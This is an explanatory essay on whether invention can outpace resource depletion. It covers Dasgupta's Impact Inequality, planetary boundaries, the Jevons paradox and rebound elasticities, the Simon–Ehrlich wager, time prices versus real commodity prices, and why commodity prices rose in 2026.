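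In *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2024), Nebel, Kling and colleagues adjusted World3's parameters to fit the data better. The recalibrated model still overshot and collapsed in the coming decade, with most peaks higher and a few years later, so the next ten years should be a much better test than the last fifty. Recalibration changes the parameters but not the equations, so it cannot test whether the equations leave out the kind of progress Crawford has in mind. But the collapse does not depend on one unlucky choice of 1970s parameters, and Turner found the same when he repeated earlier critics' changes to the model.

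### The Dasgupta Review's inequality

The Dasgupta Review makes a similar case without a simulated collapse and in the ordinary terms of economics. Groom and Turk (2021), in *Reflections on the Dasgupta Review on the Economics of Biodiversity*, call its diagnosis orthodox. The central idea is a comparison between what people demand from nature each year and what nature regenerates:

N × y / α > G(S)

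The left side is Ehrlich and Holdren's impact identity in different notation. N is population, y is output per person, and α is efficiency, here the output per unit of demand on nature, so dividing by α is the same as multiplying by intensity. Dasgupta adds the right side, where S is the stock of living nature and G is how much it regenerates in a year, and calls the whole expression the Impact Inequality. As long as demand exceeds regeneration, the stock shrinks. A smaller stock also regenerates less, at least in the range where Dasgupta thinks the world now is, so the gap widens even if demand stays the same.

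Demand includes what people take and the waste they return, and improving one can worsen the other. When ranchers clear part of the Amazon, the land yields more food, but fertilisers and pesticides then damage its soils and water. Solar panels reduce carbon emissions but need minerals, and miners often clear forest to reach them.

Dasgupta takes his estimate of the gap from Mathis Wackernagel and Bert Beyers, who calculate how much land and sea people would need to meet current demands sustainably. They give more weight to ecosystems that do more per square metre. A marsh stores ten times as much carbon as a temperate forest, so it counts ten times as much. On this measure, demand rose from about one Earth's worth in 1970 to 1.7 in 2019, then fell to 1.6 in 2020 because of the pandemic. Adding up every ecosystem in one unit is a drastic simplification. Dasgupta describes a similar step in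 his own framework as "heroic (read impossible!)" and says the exact number matters less than the fact that demand exceeds supply.

He also calculates how fast technology would have to improve. Since 1970, world output has grown by about 3.4% a year and the ratio of demand to regeneration has risen by 1.1% a year, while he estimates that regeneration has fallen by 1.2% a year. These rates imply that efficiency has improved by 3.5% a year. To close the gap by 2030 with the same growth and the same decline in nature, efficiency would have had to improve by 10% a year. Even with no growth and almost no further decline, it would have had to improve by 5.5% a year. Much of the 10% figure is due to the short deadline. With thirty years instead of ten, and growth and decline as before, the same calculation gives about 6.4% a year.

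By these figures, efficiency has improved slightly faster than output has grown, so demand has hardly changed, and the gap has widened because nature's capacity to regenerate has shrunk. If so, technology could keep up with economic growth and the gap could still widen. But the figures are too rough to establish this. Dasgupta combines data from different periods and takes the decline in regeneration from an estimate of natural wealth that includes coal, oil and minerals, which do not regenerate. He presents the calculation as an illustration and says he mixed the data because better data were lacking.

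He also argues, more boldly, that world output cannot grow forever because regeneration and α both have upper limits. He supports the limit on α by analogy with an engine, which can never turn heat into work with perfect efficiency. The analogy makes it plausible that people can never eliminate waste altogether, but it does not show that the value people get from each unit of demand on nature has a maximum. Daly and Georgescu-Roegen left the same gap in their arguments about materials.

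### Planetary boundaries

In 2009 Johan Rockström and other Earth scientists tried to identify which limits matter. They named nine processes that keep the planet in roughly the condition of the Holocene, the stable period of about 11,000 years in which people developed farming. For each, they looked for a measurable quantity and a level beyond which the risk of large, possibly irreversible change would rise. Where scientists think a threshold exists but are unsure where, they set the boundary at the safe end of the uncertain range. For carbon dioxide they chose 350 parts per million, the bottom of a range running to 450. The atmosphere passed that level in the late 1980s, though Dasgupta stresses that such a boundary is not a tipping point.

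According to the German broadcaster DW, scientists judged that people had crossed three planetary boundaries in 2009, four in 2015 and six in 2023. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research now publishes a yearly assessment, and its *Planetary Health Check* (2026) puts the number at seven. Sangomla (2026), in *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends*, lists four in the high-risk zone: climate change, the state of the living world, flows of nitrogen and phosphorus, and "novel entities", meaning synthetic chemicals and other substances new to nature. The other three, land use, fresh water and ocean acidification, are at a lower level of risk. The count rose partly because scientists measured more boundaries, since in 2015 they had not yet set a figure for novel entities.

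The ozone layer and fine particles in the air are still within their planetary boundaries, and We Don't Have Time's *Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken* (2026) reports that both have improved over the past decade. Globaïa's *Planetary Health Check 2026* (2026) credits the ozone layer's recovery to the international ban on the chemicals that were destroying it. Technology helped, because manufacturers found substitutes, but without the ban the makers of the old chemicals would have had little reason to give them up.

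Critics object to setting global limits on local processes. The Breakthrough Institute, a Californian research group that favours technological solutions, argued in 2012 that six of the nine processes, including land use, fresh water and nitrogen, have no threshold at the global scale. Using less water in Norway does nothing for a dry river in India. Many African farmers would benefit from more nitrogen, while other regions have far too much. Global averages can also hide unsafe levels in some regions, as We Don't Have Time notes for airborne particles.

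Scientists have responded by developing regional boundaries for several of the processes. They also argue that local destruction can have global effects, as the loss of the Amazon rainforest would. The critics nevertheless seem right that the nine processes differ in kind. Carbon dioxide and ozone-destroying gases mix through the whole atmosphere, so their global totals have a definite meaning. For water or nitrogen, the global figure is closer to a general warning, and crossing seven of the nine boundaries does not mean that the earth has passed seven tipping points. Dasgupta grants that the concept may have proved problematic but finds it useful for classifying the processes that keep the planet habitable.

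### Weak and strong sustainability

Under weak sustainability, people may run down nature if they leave their descendants enough additional machines, better schools and knowledge to keep the total value of all capital from falling. Strong sustainability does not allow some natural capital to be replaced this way. Daly, a leading defender of the strong version, often pointed out that the number of boats once limited the fish catch, but now the number of fish does, so more boats cannot make up for a lack of fish.

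Dasgupta measures total capital as "inclusive wealth". He multiplies the amount of each asset by its accounting price, which is what one more unit would contribute to human well-being, and adds the results. He cites estimates by Shunsuke Managi and Pushpam Kumar for 140 countries between 1992 and 2014. Per person, produced capital such as machines and buildings doubled, human capital (education and health) rose by about 13%, and natural capital fell by nearly 40%. The total stock of natural capital shrank by about a quarter, and population growth accounts for the rest of the per-person fall.

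Whether people became richer or poorer overall depends on how each kind of capital is priced. If produced and human capital had equal value in 1992, total wealth per person rose unless natural capital made up more than about 59% of the total. At market prices its share was probably lower, so the world would pass the weak test. But Managi and Kumar counted only minerals, fossil fuels, farmland, timber and other forest products, and fisheries as natural capital. They left out pollination and clean rivers, and the market prices they used for the rest reflect little of what an ecosystem does besides producing things to sell.

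Adding up wealth in this way need not assume that machines can replace everything. Mereconomics' *The fault is not in economics* (2021) explains that the correct price of an asset depends on how much of it is left and whether anything can replace it. If nothing can, the price becomes enormous as the asset dwindles, and no number of new factories makes up for losing the last of it. With perfect prices, the weak test would therefore protect anything irreplaceable.

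The practical disagreement is about what to do when nobody knows those prices. Relying on estimates risks destroying something essential because its estimated price was too low. Preserving nature itself, rather than its estimated value, avoids that mistake, but somebody still has to choose what to preserve, since few people would keep every marsh regardless of expense. The case for preserving a fixed minimum is strongest where a threshold may be close, the loss would be permanent and no substitute is foreseeable. It is much weaker for a copper deposit, even though copper is also natural capital.

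## The argument that efficiency raises total use

Dasgupta's inequality divides output by efficiency, so doubling efficiency halves the demand on nature as long as output stays the same. In *The Coal Question*, Jevons argued that output would not stay the same. Many of his contemporaries thought Britain could make up for scarce coal by burning it more efficiently. A good engine of the 1860s did only about a sixth of the work its coal could in theory supply, so there was plenty of room for improvement. Jevons replied that it was "wholly a confusion of ideas" to expect economical use of fuel to reduce consumption.

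### Jevons on steam and iron

If ironmasters find a way to smelt iron with less coal, their profits rise, investors build more furnaces, the price of iron falls and customers buy more of it. Jevons thought the extra furnaces would eventually burn more coal than the improvement saved. He conceded that this might not happen within every trade, but growth in one trade also stimulated others, which burned coal too. He excluded household fires from this argument, though they used about a third of Britain's coal. If families burned less at home, he thought, most of the coal they saved would remain for later generations.

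Jevons's main evidence was the history of the steam engine. Thomas Savery's early engine wasted so much heat that hardly anyone could afford to run it, so it used almost no coal overall. By his figures, a bushel of coal could raise 5.6 million pounds of water by one foot in an average engine of 1769, and 43 million pounds in an average Cornish engine of 1830. Each improvement made steam affordable for more jobs, including draining the coal mines. He expected further improvements to do the same for steam ploughs, which were not yet clearly cheaper than horses, and for steamships, where burning less coal also left more room for cargo.

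Jevons was right that coal use would keep growing as engines improved. British output rose for nearly fifty years after he wrote and peaked in 1913 at 292 million tons, though this was little more than half of what the growth rate of his day would have produced. Blair Fix's *A Tour of the Jevons Paradox* (2024) notes that Britain now mines less coal than it did in 1700, and concludes that Jevons was right about exhaustion but expected it too soon. That gives Jevons too much credit, because oil, gas and other sources replaced much of the coal.

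Jevons had considered substitutes and dismissed them. He calculated that a single large ironworks would need 1,000 windmills, and that replacing Britain's coal with wood would take forests two and a half times the size of the country. Petroleum worked well but seemed too scarce and expensive. He thought it "just possible" that people would one day collect sunbeams. He also argued that progress would favour coal, because engineers had already brought windmills and waterwheels close to maximum efficiency, while steam engines could still become three times as efficient. His comparison was sensible for the machines of the 1860s, but it didn't account for new kinds of machine.

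The economist John Maynard Keynes called Jevons's argument about coal "over-strained and exaggerated" in 1936, according to *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2001). That criticism seems fair when applied to Jevons's forecast of national decline. His argument that efficiency raises total use is separate, and can be right even if the coal never runs out.

### When an efficiency gain backfires

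Whether a gain in efficiency raises or lowers energy use depends on how strongly people respond to a cheaper service. Let E be the energy used, ε the efficiency and S the service obtained, such as kilometres driven or tonnes of iron smelted:

S = ε × E

If energy costs p per unit, each unit of the service costs p/ε. Let η be the price elasticity of demand for the service, which is the percentage by which demand rises when its price falls by 1%. If η stays constant, and A stands for everything else that affects demand, then

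S = A × (p/ε)^(−η)

Dividing by ε gives the energy used:

E = A × p^(−η) × ε^(η−1)

With the energy price fixed, energy use therefore varies as ε^(η−1). Improving efficiency lowers energy use if η is below one and raises it if η is above one. The table shows the effect of doubling efficiency, which would halve energy use if people used the same amount of the service.

| Elasticity of demand (η) | Change in service used | Change in energy used | Rebound |
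|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | −50% | 0% |
| 0.3 | +23% | −38% | 23% |
| 1 | +100% | None | 100% |
| 1.5 | +183% | +41% | 183% |

The same calculation applies to other resources, such as irrigation water. But it treats energy as the only cost of the service, which is rarely true. Suppose fuel makes up 20% of the cost of a service and the other costs per unit stay the same. Doubling efficiency then makes the service only 10% cheaper. With a price elasticity of 1.5, people use 17% more of it, and energy use falls by 41% instead of rising by 41%, as it would if fuel were the only cost. For a small efficiency gain to raise energy use in this case, the elasticity would have to exceed five.

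The elasticity can also change over time. Few farmers want a steam plough while it costs slightly more than a team of horses, but a small further saving could persuade thousands to buy one. Demand can be very elastic at that point, and much less so once most farms have steam ploughs. This helps explain why Jevons saw so much evidence for his view, as he was writing when steam was still spreading into new trades.

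### From one user to the whole economy

The formula covers only the direct rebound. *UKERC Review of Evidence for the Rebound Effect* (Sorrell and Dimitropoulos, 2007), a report for the UK Energy Research Centre, also describes several indirect effects. One comes from spending the money saved. If energy accounts for 8% of the cost of whatever people buy instead, each pound they save on fuel leads to about eight pence of new spending on energy. The figure would be higher if they bought a flight. Another indirect effect is the energy used to make and install the new equipment.

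Lower demand can also make fuel cheaper for everyone else. Suppose efficient cars reduce the demand for oil, and each 1% fall in the oil price leads users to buy 0.5% more and producers to supply 0.5% less. Half of the original saving then disappears. If producers pumped the same amount whatever the price, the whole saving would disappear. This effect cannot cause backfire by itself unless a lower price makes producers pump more. But when a country cuts its own oil use, other countries can burn part of the oil it saves, which reduces the benefit to the climate.

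The last way efficiency can raise energy use is through economic growth. If energy accounts for 5% of costs, using it 10% more efficiently raises output by only about 0.5%, which is too little to undo much of the saving. The effect can be far larger if the new technology also saves labour or makes better products. Watt's engines burned less coal, and cranks and governors also made steam engines better at driving machinery. Sorrell and Dimitropoulos think it is misleading to credit all the later growth in coal use to fuel efficiency, but also misleading to separate improvements that depended on one another.

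People disagree about backfire partly because they disagree about what counts as an efficiency gain. A personal computer uses much less energy than an old mainframe, but it is also a new product that people use in new ways. Backfire looks common if all the energy that computers now use counts as rebound, but much rarer if rebound includes only the energy that people use because computing takes less electricity. The second definition is more relevant to whether a government should promote efficiency, because people would have wanted computers for many reasons even if electricity had been free.

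### The Khazzoom–Brookes postulate

Two economists revived Jevons's argument in the 1980s. Daniel Khazzoom complained that California's efficiency standards for household appliances ignored rebound, and Leonard Brookes, of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, argued that greater efficiency would raise energy use across the whole economy. Harry Saunders (1992), in *The Khazzoom-Brookes Postulate and Neoclassical Growth*, named their claim and stated it precisely. The postulate is that, if real energy prices stay fixed, efficiency gains raise energy use above what it would have been without them.

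Saunders tested it in a standard model of economic growth, letting technology improve by 1.2% a year until 2100. When he used the Cobb–Douglas production function, which Solow and Stiglitz had used for exhaustible resources, efficiency always backfired. The reason is that firms in a Cobb–Douglas economy spend a fixed share of the value of their output, β, on energy. If Q is output and p is the price of energy relative to other goods, then

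p × E = β × Q, so E = β × Q / p

In the model, energy use rises in proportion to output when the price of energy is fixed, so anything that raises output raises energy use, even an invention that saves only labour. Suppose energy spending is 5% of output and energy efficiency doubles while capital and labour stay the same. Firms use the cheaper energy services in place of workers and machines until energy spending is again 5% of output. Output and energy use both end up 3.7% higher. Energy use would have halved if firms had used the same amount of energy services as before, so the rebound is about 107%.

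The result depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs. With a more general production function, energy per unit of output varies as ε^(σ−1), the formula for a single service with σ in place of η. If σ is 0.5, doubling efficiency in this example cuts energy use by 28%, even after allowing for extra output. *The Energy Rebound Battle*, in Issues in Science and Technology, likewise explains that the case for saving energy through efficiency came to depend on how easily energy could replace labour, capital and materials.

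The Cobb–Douglas formula, which is used to show that capital can replace a dwindling resource, also implies that efficiency gains alone will not save energy. If capital can easily replace energy, cheap energy services can also easily replace capital. However, Saunders assumes that people can buy as much energy as they like at a fixed price. In the economies that Solow and Stiglitz studied, the resource becomes more expensive as it runs down, which limits its use. Saunders later concluded, in a passage that Sorrell and Dimitropoulos quote, that where substitution is easy, a carbon tax reduces fuel use cheaply, while efficiency programmes risk a large rebound. Where substitution is difficult, the tax is costly but efficiency programmes work better.

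The economist Richard Howarth objected in 1997 that people need equipment as well as fuel to obtain an energy service. He assumed that they combine the two in fixed proportions, and found backfire unlikely. When Saunders replaced the fixed proportions with another Cobb–Douglas function, the model produced backfire again. Sorrell and Dimitropoulos show that some common production functions always produce backfire and others never do, so choosing one of these functions determines the result.

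The growth model also treats efficiency improvements as free, assumes full employment and lets owners move capital between uses at no cost. Saunders wrote that the analysis was "by no means proving the postulate" but made it harder to dismiss. After reviewing the wider evidence, Sorrell and Dimitropoulos concluded that nobody had shown that every cost-effective efficiency gain raises energy use, but they thought economy-wide rebound was probably larger than most analysts assumed.

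### Does efficiency cause technological sprawl?

Fix goes much further, arguing that efficiency "always" backfires for fossil fuels and is a catalyst for "technological sprawl", the spread of machines into more parts of life. By his figures, American machines converted about 4% of the energy in fuels and other primary sources into useful work in 1900 and nearly 12% in 2000, while energy use per person also roughly tripled. Engines that turn heat into motion have become about forty times as efficient since 1712, while the world's fossil fuel use per person has risen. The efficiency of Bitcoin mining, in which computers compete to solve puzzles for payment in the currency, rose a millionfold between 2010 and 2024, as did its electricity use.

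These trends are real, but they don't show how much of the extra use efficiency caused. Growth can also cause efficiency, because a growing industry can afford more research and larger, more efficient plants. For example, American aluminium output grew by 11.1% a year between 1900 and 1987, while the energy efficiency of production improved by only 1.0% a year. Even if energy had been the only cost, efficiency could explain that growth only if demand had a price elasticity of about 11. The same problem applies to Jevons's Scottish iron industry. Its coal use per ton of iron fell to less than a third while its total coal use rose tenfold, so its iron output must have risen more than thirtyfold. Efficiency could explain that increase only if the elasticity were about three, or higher once other costs are included. Scottish producers could also have won customers from ironworks elsewhere, which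 would have reduced coal use there.

Data on British lighting can support or contradict the claim that efficiency raises energy use, depending on how much of the growth in demand is attributed to rising incomes. Sorrell and Dimitropoulos reproduce estimates by Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson that lighting became 1,000 times as efficient between 1800 and 2000. The price of light fell to about 0.03% of its original level, and consumption per person rose more than 6,500-fold. If the lower price explains the whole increase, the price elasticity of demand was slightly above one, and the efficiency gains increased energy use. But incomes also rose fifteenfold. If demand for light grew in proportion to income as well, the price elasticity was only about 0.75, and people would have used even more energy for lighting without the efficiency gains.

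Bitcoin is a special case because the network makes its puzzles harder as miners add computing power, so better chips do not produce more coins overall. Competition encourages miners to keep adding machines until their costs approach the value of the coins they earn. More efficient chips therefore save little electricity, which is a rebound of nearly 100%. But much of the growth in electricity use is probably due to the rise in bitcoin's price, from less than a dollar in 2010 to tens of thousands of dollars in 2024.

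Fix also finds backfire in nature. An elephant supports about 1,600 grams of body for each watt it uses and a mouse only 66 grams, yet the elephant uses far more energy in total. But body size affects both numbers, so we can't infer from this comparison what would happen if mice became more efficient. Fix finds the opposite pattern among bacteria, and he suspects this is because they cannot grow large.

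Those who credit efficiency with huge savings can make the opposite mistake. They often multiply today's output by an earlier year's energy use per unit of output, then count the difference between that figure and actual energy use as energy saved. Brookes objected that output might not have grown so much without the efficiency gains. He was right about the method, but that does not show that the true saving was zero or negative.

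Sorrell and Dimitropoulos suggest, more plausibly, that backfire is most likely with technologies that have many possible uses and improve other kinds of productivity too, especially while they are still spreading through industry. Their main examples are steam engines and electric motors. They consider it least likely with something like home insulation, which does one job and has little effect on the rest of the economy.

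Fix proposes that governments stop funding research into fossil-fuel efficiency and spend the money on renewable energy. The spending on renewables may be worthwhile for other reasons. But if demand for a service has an elasticity of 0.3, fuel use is about 60% higher when its efficiency is prevented from doubling than when it doubles. Cutting the efficiency research therefore only works if backfire is as common as he believes.

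### Extra use as a benefit and as damage

Saving energy is only one possible aim of efficiency. A family that could barely heat two rooms and can now heat four may save no fuel, but it is better off. With a rebound of 100%, people get more of the service for the same energy, and the damage from producing and burning the fuel stays the same. An optimist can reasonably call that progress, though a pessimist can point out that the damage was already too high.

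Backfire makes the choice harder. In the example with an elasticity of 1.5, people get nearly three times as much of the service but use 41% more energy. If the energy price covered all the harm that energy causes, the extra use would be worth more to users than its full cost. If the price leaves out damage to the climate or to a river, users may gain less than others lose. Jevons saw a similar conflict between generations. He called the growth that efficiency brought "gratifying in the present" but thought it would end cheap coal sooner.

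A tax can turn more of the efficiency gain into energy savings. If efficiency doubles and a tax doubles the price of fuel, the service costs users the same as before, so they use the same amount of it and energy use halves. Users lose the benefit of a cheaper service, though the government can return the tax revenue to them. A binding limit on total fuel use would also prevent backfire, however strongly demand responds to price.

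### Extraction, substitutes and cleaner processes

Technology can also make fuel cheaper to extract, replace it, or reduce the pollution from burning it, and Jevons's argument applies differently in each case.

Better extraction lowers the price of energy without reducing the amount needed for each unit of the service. In the formula, p falls while ε stays the same, so total use rises whenever the elasticity is above zero. With an elasticity of 0.3, doubling the efficiency of use cuts energy use by 38%, but halving the price of energy raises it by 23%. Improved drilling and mining are among the optimists' best evidence against scarcity, but they are also the kind of progress most certain to increase extraction. The extra extraction may do little harm if the material is plentiful and clean to produce, but with coal or oil it adds to environmental damage.

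A filter on a power station's chimney reduces pollution but does not usually make electricity cheaper, so it gives people no reason to use more. It may raise the price slightly and reduce demand. The main risk is that cleaning up one kind of damage takes extra fuel or materials, as carbon capture does.

When a resource has a substitute, extra demand need not fall on the original resource. If solar power makes electricity cheaper, people may use more electricity while power stations burn less coal. Fix points out that the world's use of renewable energy has grown enormously since 1965, but fossil-fuel use has also grown, so renewables have so far added to fossil fuels rather than replaced them. This is a fair warning against assuming that every solar panel saves coal, though fossil-fuel use might have grown even faster without renewables. If a substitute does reduce demand for coal, the price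 of coal may fall and other users may burn some of what was saved.

Jevons did not make this distinction for petroleum. He expected natural supplies to remain small, and the only artificial supply came from distilling coal, so he called wider use of petroleum "only a new way of pushing the consumption of coal". Natural wells held far more than he expected, and ships that switched to oil stopped burning coal.

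## Do prices show that raw materials are growing scarcer?

If depletion were overtaking invention, metals and fuels should become more expensive over time. Simon and Ehrlich agreed on this, so they could settle part of their dispute with a bet. In *Social Science Quarterly*, Simon offered to bet $10,000 that raw materials outside government control would not cost more in the long run. His opponents could pick the materials and any date more than a year away.

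### The wager of 1980

Ehrlich accepted, together with his colleagues Holdren and John Harte. They chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and on paper they bought $200 worth of each at the prices of 29 September 1980. If the basket's inflation-adjusted price was higher ten years later, Simon would pay them the difference. If it was lower, they would pay him.

The world's population grew by about 850 million in those ten years, but the real price of all five metals fell. According to Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025), tin and tungsten fell by more than 60% and copper by about 20%, while nickel and chromium became only slightly cheaper. In October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

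The basket's real price fell by 36%, although that sum is easily misread as a 58% fall. Human Progress, a website that promotes Simon's ideas, reports that the basket cost $1,004 in 1990 and that general prices had risen by 57%. To keep its real value, the basket would have had to cost about $1,570. It fell short by about $566 in 1990 dollars, which is close to what Ehrlich paid. Tin and tungsten account for at least two-thirds of the fall.

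The Adam Smith Institute's *A little detail about the Simon Ehrlich bet* explains why the prices of three of the metals fell so far. Copper producers adopted a chemical process that let them use oxide ores they had previously left alone. The International Tin Council, which had kept tin expensive by buying it up, went bust in 1985. Tungsten fell as China opened up and began exporting large amounts. The institute argues that Simon was betting on such events, because new methods and new suppliers keep appearing. That fits copper and perhaps tungsten, but tin fell largely because a cartel could no longer hold up its price, which has little to do with ore or invention. Simon had excluded government-controlled materials from his original offer, so tin was an odd metal for the two sides to agree on.

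### Was Simon lucky?

Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, repeated the bet for every possible starting year. They used inflation-adjusted American prices for the five metals from 1900 to 2008 and assumed a purchase of equal dollar amounts of each metal at the start of each period. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the 99 ten-year bets and 59.5% of the 84 bets lasting 25 years. The decade that Simon and Ehrlich actually bet on was one of the 15 worst for Ehrlich.

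Simon was clearly lucky in his dates, but the same results give little support to the idea that metals are steadily running out. Ehrlich's average gain was 12.8% over ten years and 15.0% over 25. If prices had risen steadily at the ten-year rate, the 25-year gain would have been about 35%. The periods also overlap, and 109 years of prices contain only about ten separate decades, so a single boom can have a large effect on the average. An earlier version of the study, which stopped at 2007, found an average ten-year gain of 10.5%, according to *Luck or insight?* (Pooley and Tupy, 2020). If the other figures stayed the same, adding one more period, 1998 to 2008, raised the average to 12.8%, which implies that the basket's real price more than tripled in that decade.

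The design of the bet also favoured Ehrlich. Suppose each of the five metals is equally likely to double or halve in price over a decade, independently of the others. The prices have no trend, since a doubling and a halving cancel out. But if two metals double and three halve, $1,000 of metal becomes $1,100. Ehrlich would lose only if at least four metals halved, so he would win 81% of the time. Actual metal prices usually move less than this and tend to move together, so the advantage is smaller in practice. It may still help explain why Our World in Data found a fairly even split when it scored each metal separately for each calendar decade since 1900.

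Emmett and Grabowski (2022), in *Better lucky than good*, treated Simon's side of the bet as a short sale, in which an investor sells a borrowed asset and profits if it is cheaper to buy back later. Simon could win at most the value of Ehrlich's basket, if the metals became worthless, but his potential losses were unlimited. *More evidence that Julian Simon was lucky in the Simon-Ehrlich bet* (2022), an economist's summary of their article, explains that Simon should have insisted on as many materials as possible, because any five can rise by chance. With a broader basket, Ehrlich would still have lost in 1990, but by a few hundred dollars less. Emmett and Grabowski also simulated the bet many times, and Simon won only 37% of the time. That is close to what Kiel and colleagues found, but it hardly confirms their result independently if the simulation depends on how the same metals behaved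 in the past.

Ten years is too short to test either man's view. Our World in Data finds that real prices for the five metals are now roughly what they were in 1900, with chromium a possible exception, although the world mines 40 times as much copper a year and 250 times as much nickel. Ehrlich's theory did not predict this, but prices have not declined steadily either, so Simon's win in 1990 made his case look stronger than the longer record does.

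### The bets Simon refused

In May 1995 Simon challenged environmentalists again in an article in the *San Francisco Chronicle*. As *The Scientist* reported at the time, he offered to bet on any trend in "material human welfare". Three days later Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider named 15 trends and offered to bet $1,000 on each that it would get worse within ten years.

Five of their trends concerned the air: global temperature, carbon dioxide, nitrous oxide, ground-level ozone and Asia's sulphur dioxide emissions. Five were amounts per person of fertile cropland, farm soil, rice and wheat, firewood in developing countries, and ocean fish caught. They also expected less tropical forest, fewer species, more deaths from AIDS, lower sperm counts and a wider wealth gap between the richest and poorest tenths of humanity.

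Simon turned them down because he wanted to bet on outcomes such as life expectancy and the food supply, not on conditions that might or might not affect those outcomes. He compared himself to someone who predicts better performances at the next Olympics, but whose opponents will only bet on the state of the track.

Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak (2021), in *Care to Wager Again?*, worked out who would have won the bets. According to their scores, which Caplan quotes in *Truth Serum*, Ehrlich and Schneider would have won eleven by 2004 and Simon one, with three too uncertain to call. On the latest data available to Desrochers and colleagues, Ehrlich and Schneider would have won nine and Simon three, again with three undecided. AIDS deaths, for example, rose as Ehrlich and Schneider expected and then fell steeply.

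Simon would have done much better with his own list. Between 1994 and 2004, life expectancy rose by 2.6 years to 68.7, and by 2018 it had reached 72.6. People also had more calories and, counting fish farms, more fish. Of the measures he suggested, only skin cancer got worse. Desrochers and colleagues conclude that events had largely vindicated Simon's optimism "once again".

That conclusion depends on accepting Simon's choice of measures, and his objection was stronger for some trends than for others. Less cropland per person is no loss if each hectare yields more, and people who can afford gas stoves burn less firewood. His objection was weaker for carbon dioxide, which warms the climate for centuries after people emit it. Life expectancy can keep rising for some time while environmental conditions worsen, so a bet on it in 2004 would have missed nearly all of the harm from the carbon dioxide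 emitted in the previous ten years.

### Real prices and time prices

Pooley and Tupy answered the claim that Simon had been lucky by proposing a different measure. A time price is the working time needed to earn the money for a good:

time price = money price / hourly wage = real price / real wage

*Resources Are More Abundant Than Ever, and People Are the Reason* (Cato Unbound, 2021) calculates that the amount of work that bought an unskilled American worker one basket of the five metals in 1900 bought 5.75 baskets in 2018. The metals' real prices had hardly changed, so nearly all of that gain came from higher wages.

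Two long series show how much the choice of measure matters. In *From boom to bust* (2024), David Jacks, an economist at the National University of Singapore, compiles real commodity prices from 1850 to 2023. Human Progress' *Simon Abundance Index* (2026) uses time prices instead.

| | Jacks's series | Simon Abundance Index |
|---|---|---|
| Materials covered | 42 commodities | 50 commodities |
| What it compares prices with | Prices in general | Hourly income |
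| Change in price | +41% since 1900, +47% since 1950, +16% since 1975 | −71% from 1980 to 2025 |
| Question it answers | Have materials become more expensive relative to other goods? | Do people have to work longer to buy them? |

Both results can be true at once. Suppose a tonne of metal costs 100 hours' pay, and then its real price rises by 40% while real wages triple. The tonne now costs 100 × 1.4 / 3, or about 47 hours' pay, so its time price has fallen by 53%. But other goods that used to cost 100 hours' pay now cost about 33 on average. Workers can buy more metal than before, although metal producers have not lowered their time price as much as producers of other goods have.

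A time price therefore falls whenever wages rise faster than the price of the material, even if wages rise because of better software or schooling rather than more productive mines. The first edition of the index makes it possible to separate the effects of wages and prices. Reason's *Resources Are Almost 5 Times as Abundant as They Were in 1980* reports that average real prices fell by 36.3% between 1980 and 2017, while real hourly income rose by more than 80%. Materials that took an hour's work to buy in 1980 therefore took about 21 minutes in 2017. The fall in prices alone would have reduced the time to 38 minutes, and the rise in income alone to 33, so higher incomes contributed somewhat more than cheaper materials did. The separation is not perfect, because cheap energy and metals also help to raise wages.

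The headline figure of the Simon Abundance Index also includes population growth. An hour's work bought 3.44 times as much in 2025 as in 1980. The index multiplies this by 1.85, the factor by which population grew, to reach 636 from a base of 100. If time prices had not changed, the index would still have risen to 185 because there were more people. The gain per person is a factor of 3.44, although Human Progress describes the planet as more than six times better supplied "per capita".

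Jacks's series has weaknesses too. He combines many prices into one index by weighting each commodity by the value of its production in a chosen year, which is 1975 for the figures in the table. *160-year study of real commodity prices sees beginning of the end* describes an older edition, with 30 commodities and 2011 weights, that showed a rise of 252% since 1900 instead of 41%. That edition appeared soon after a long boom had peaked, and weights from a boom year give more influence to commodities that have become expensive.

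The result also depends on the starting year. Jacks finds three long cycles in commodity prices. The latest began in 1996, peaked in 2010 and was near its low point by 2023. Prices were high in 1980, when the Simon Abundance Index begins. In *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, Kirchner (2025) used Jacks's update for 2024 and found that the index of all 42 commodities was lower in real terms than in 1980, although Jacks had reported a rise since 1975. Of the five metals in the bet, only copper and chromium were more expensive than in 1980.

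The real price of raw materials is a better measure than the time price of whether invention has kept ahead of depletion, because it leaves out most of the general growth in productivity. It has risen by 0.28% a year since 1900, by Jacks's main estimate, so technology has fallen slightly behind poorer deposits and growing demand. A different set of weights could make the shortfall larger. Time prices are better for judging whether the rise has hurt anyone, and an average worker with a steady wage has had little trouble paying the higher prices.

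### Why commodities became expensive in 2026

In October 2025, the World Bank's *Inflationary Pressures Ease, But Geopolitical Tensions Cloud Outlook* (2025) forecast that commodity prices would fall by 7% in 2026, to their lowest level in six years. The World Bank's *Commodity Prices Set to Increase by 23% in 2026 as Global Shocks* (2026) instead forecast a 23% rise for that year, with energy prices up 32% and metal prices up 25% from 2025.

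War explains most of the rise in energy prices. Fighting in the Middle East has disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for much of the Gulf's oil and gas. The World Bank expects world oil supply to fall by 5.2% in 2026, and Brent crude, the main international benchmark, to average $91 a barrel, up from $69. Brent passed $110 in mid-October. *Oil extends rally as attacks on Gulf shipping mount* (Pan, 2026) reported a price of $95.50 on 2 December, after several tankers had struck mines.

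Gas prices support the same conclusion. According to the World Bank's *The Commodity Markets Outlook in eight charts* (2026), liquefied gas in Europe and Asia had more than doubled in price by September, while gas in the United States mostly cost less than in February. Buyers overseas were short of gas because ships could not carry enough of it out of the Gulf. The World Bank expects Brent crude to fall to $70 a barrel by 2028 as supply recovers, whereas a shortage caused by depletion would not reverse so quickly.

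High oil prices have also set off some of the responses Simon described. The World Bank expects oil consumption to fall by 2.5% in 2026, partly because of the price and partly because people are switching to electricity, especially in China. Pan reports that a Chinese state oil company's research arm thinks China's oil demand may already have peaked.

Food prices have risen less, by about 10%. The causes include disrupted grain shipments from the Black Sea, expensive fuel and fertiliser, and a very strong El Niño (the periodic warming of the Pacific that upsets harvests).

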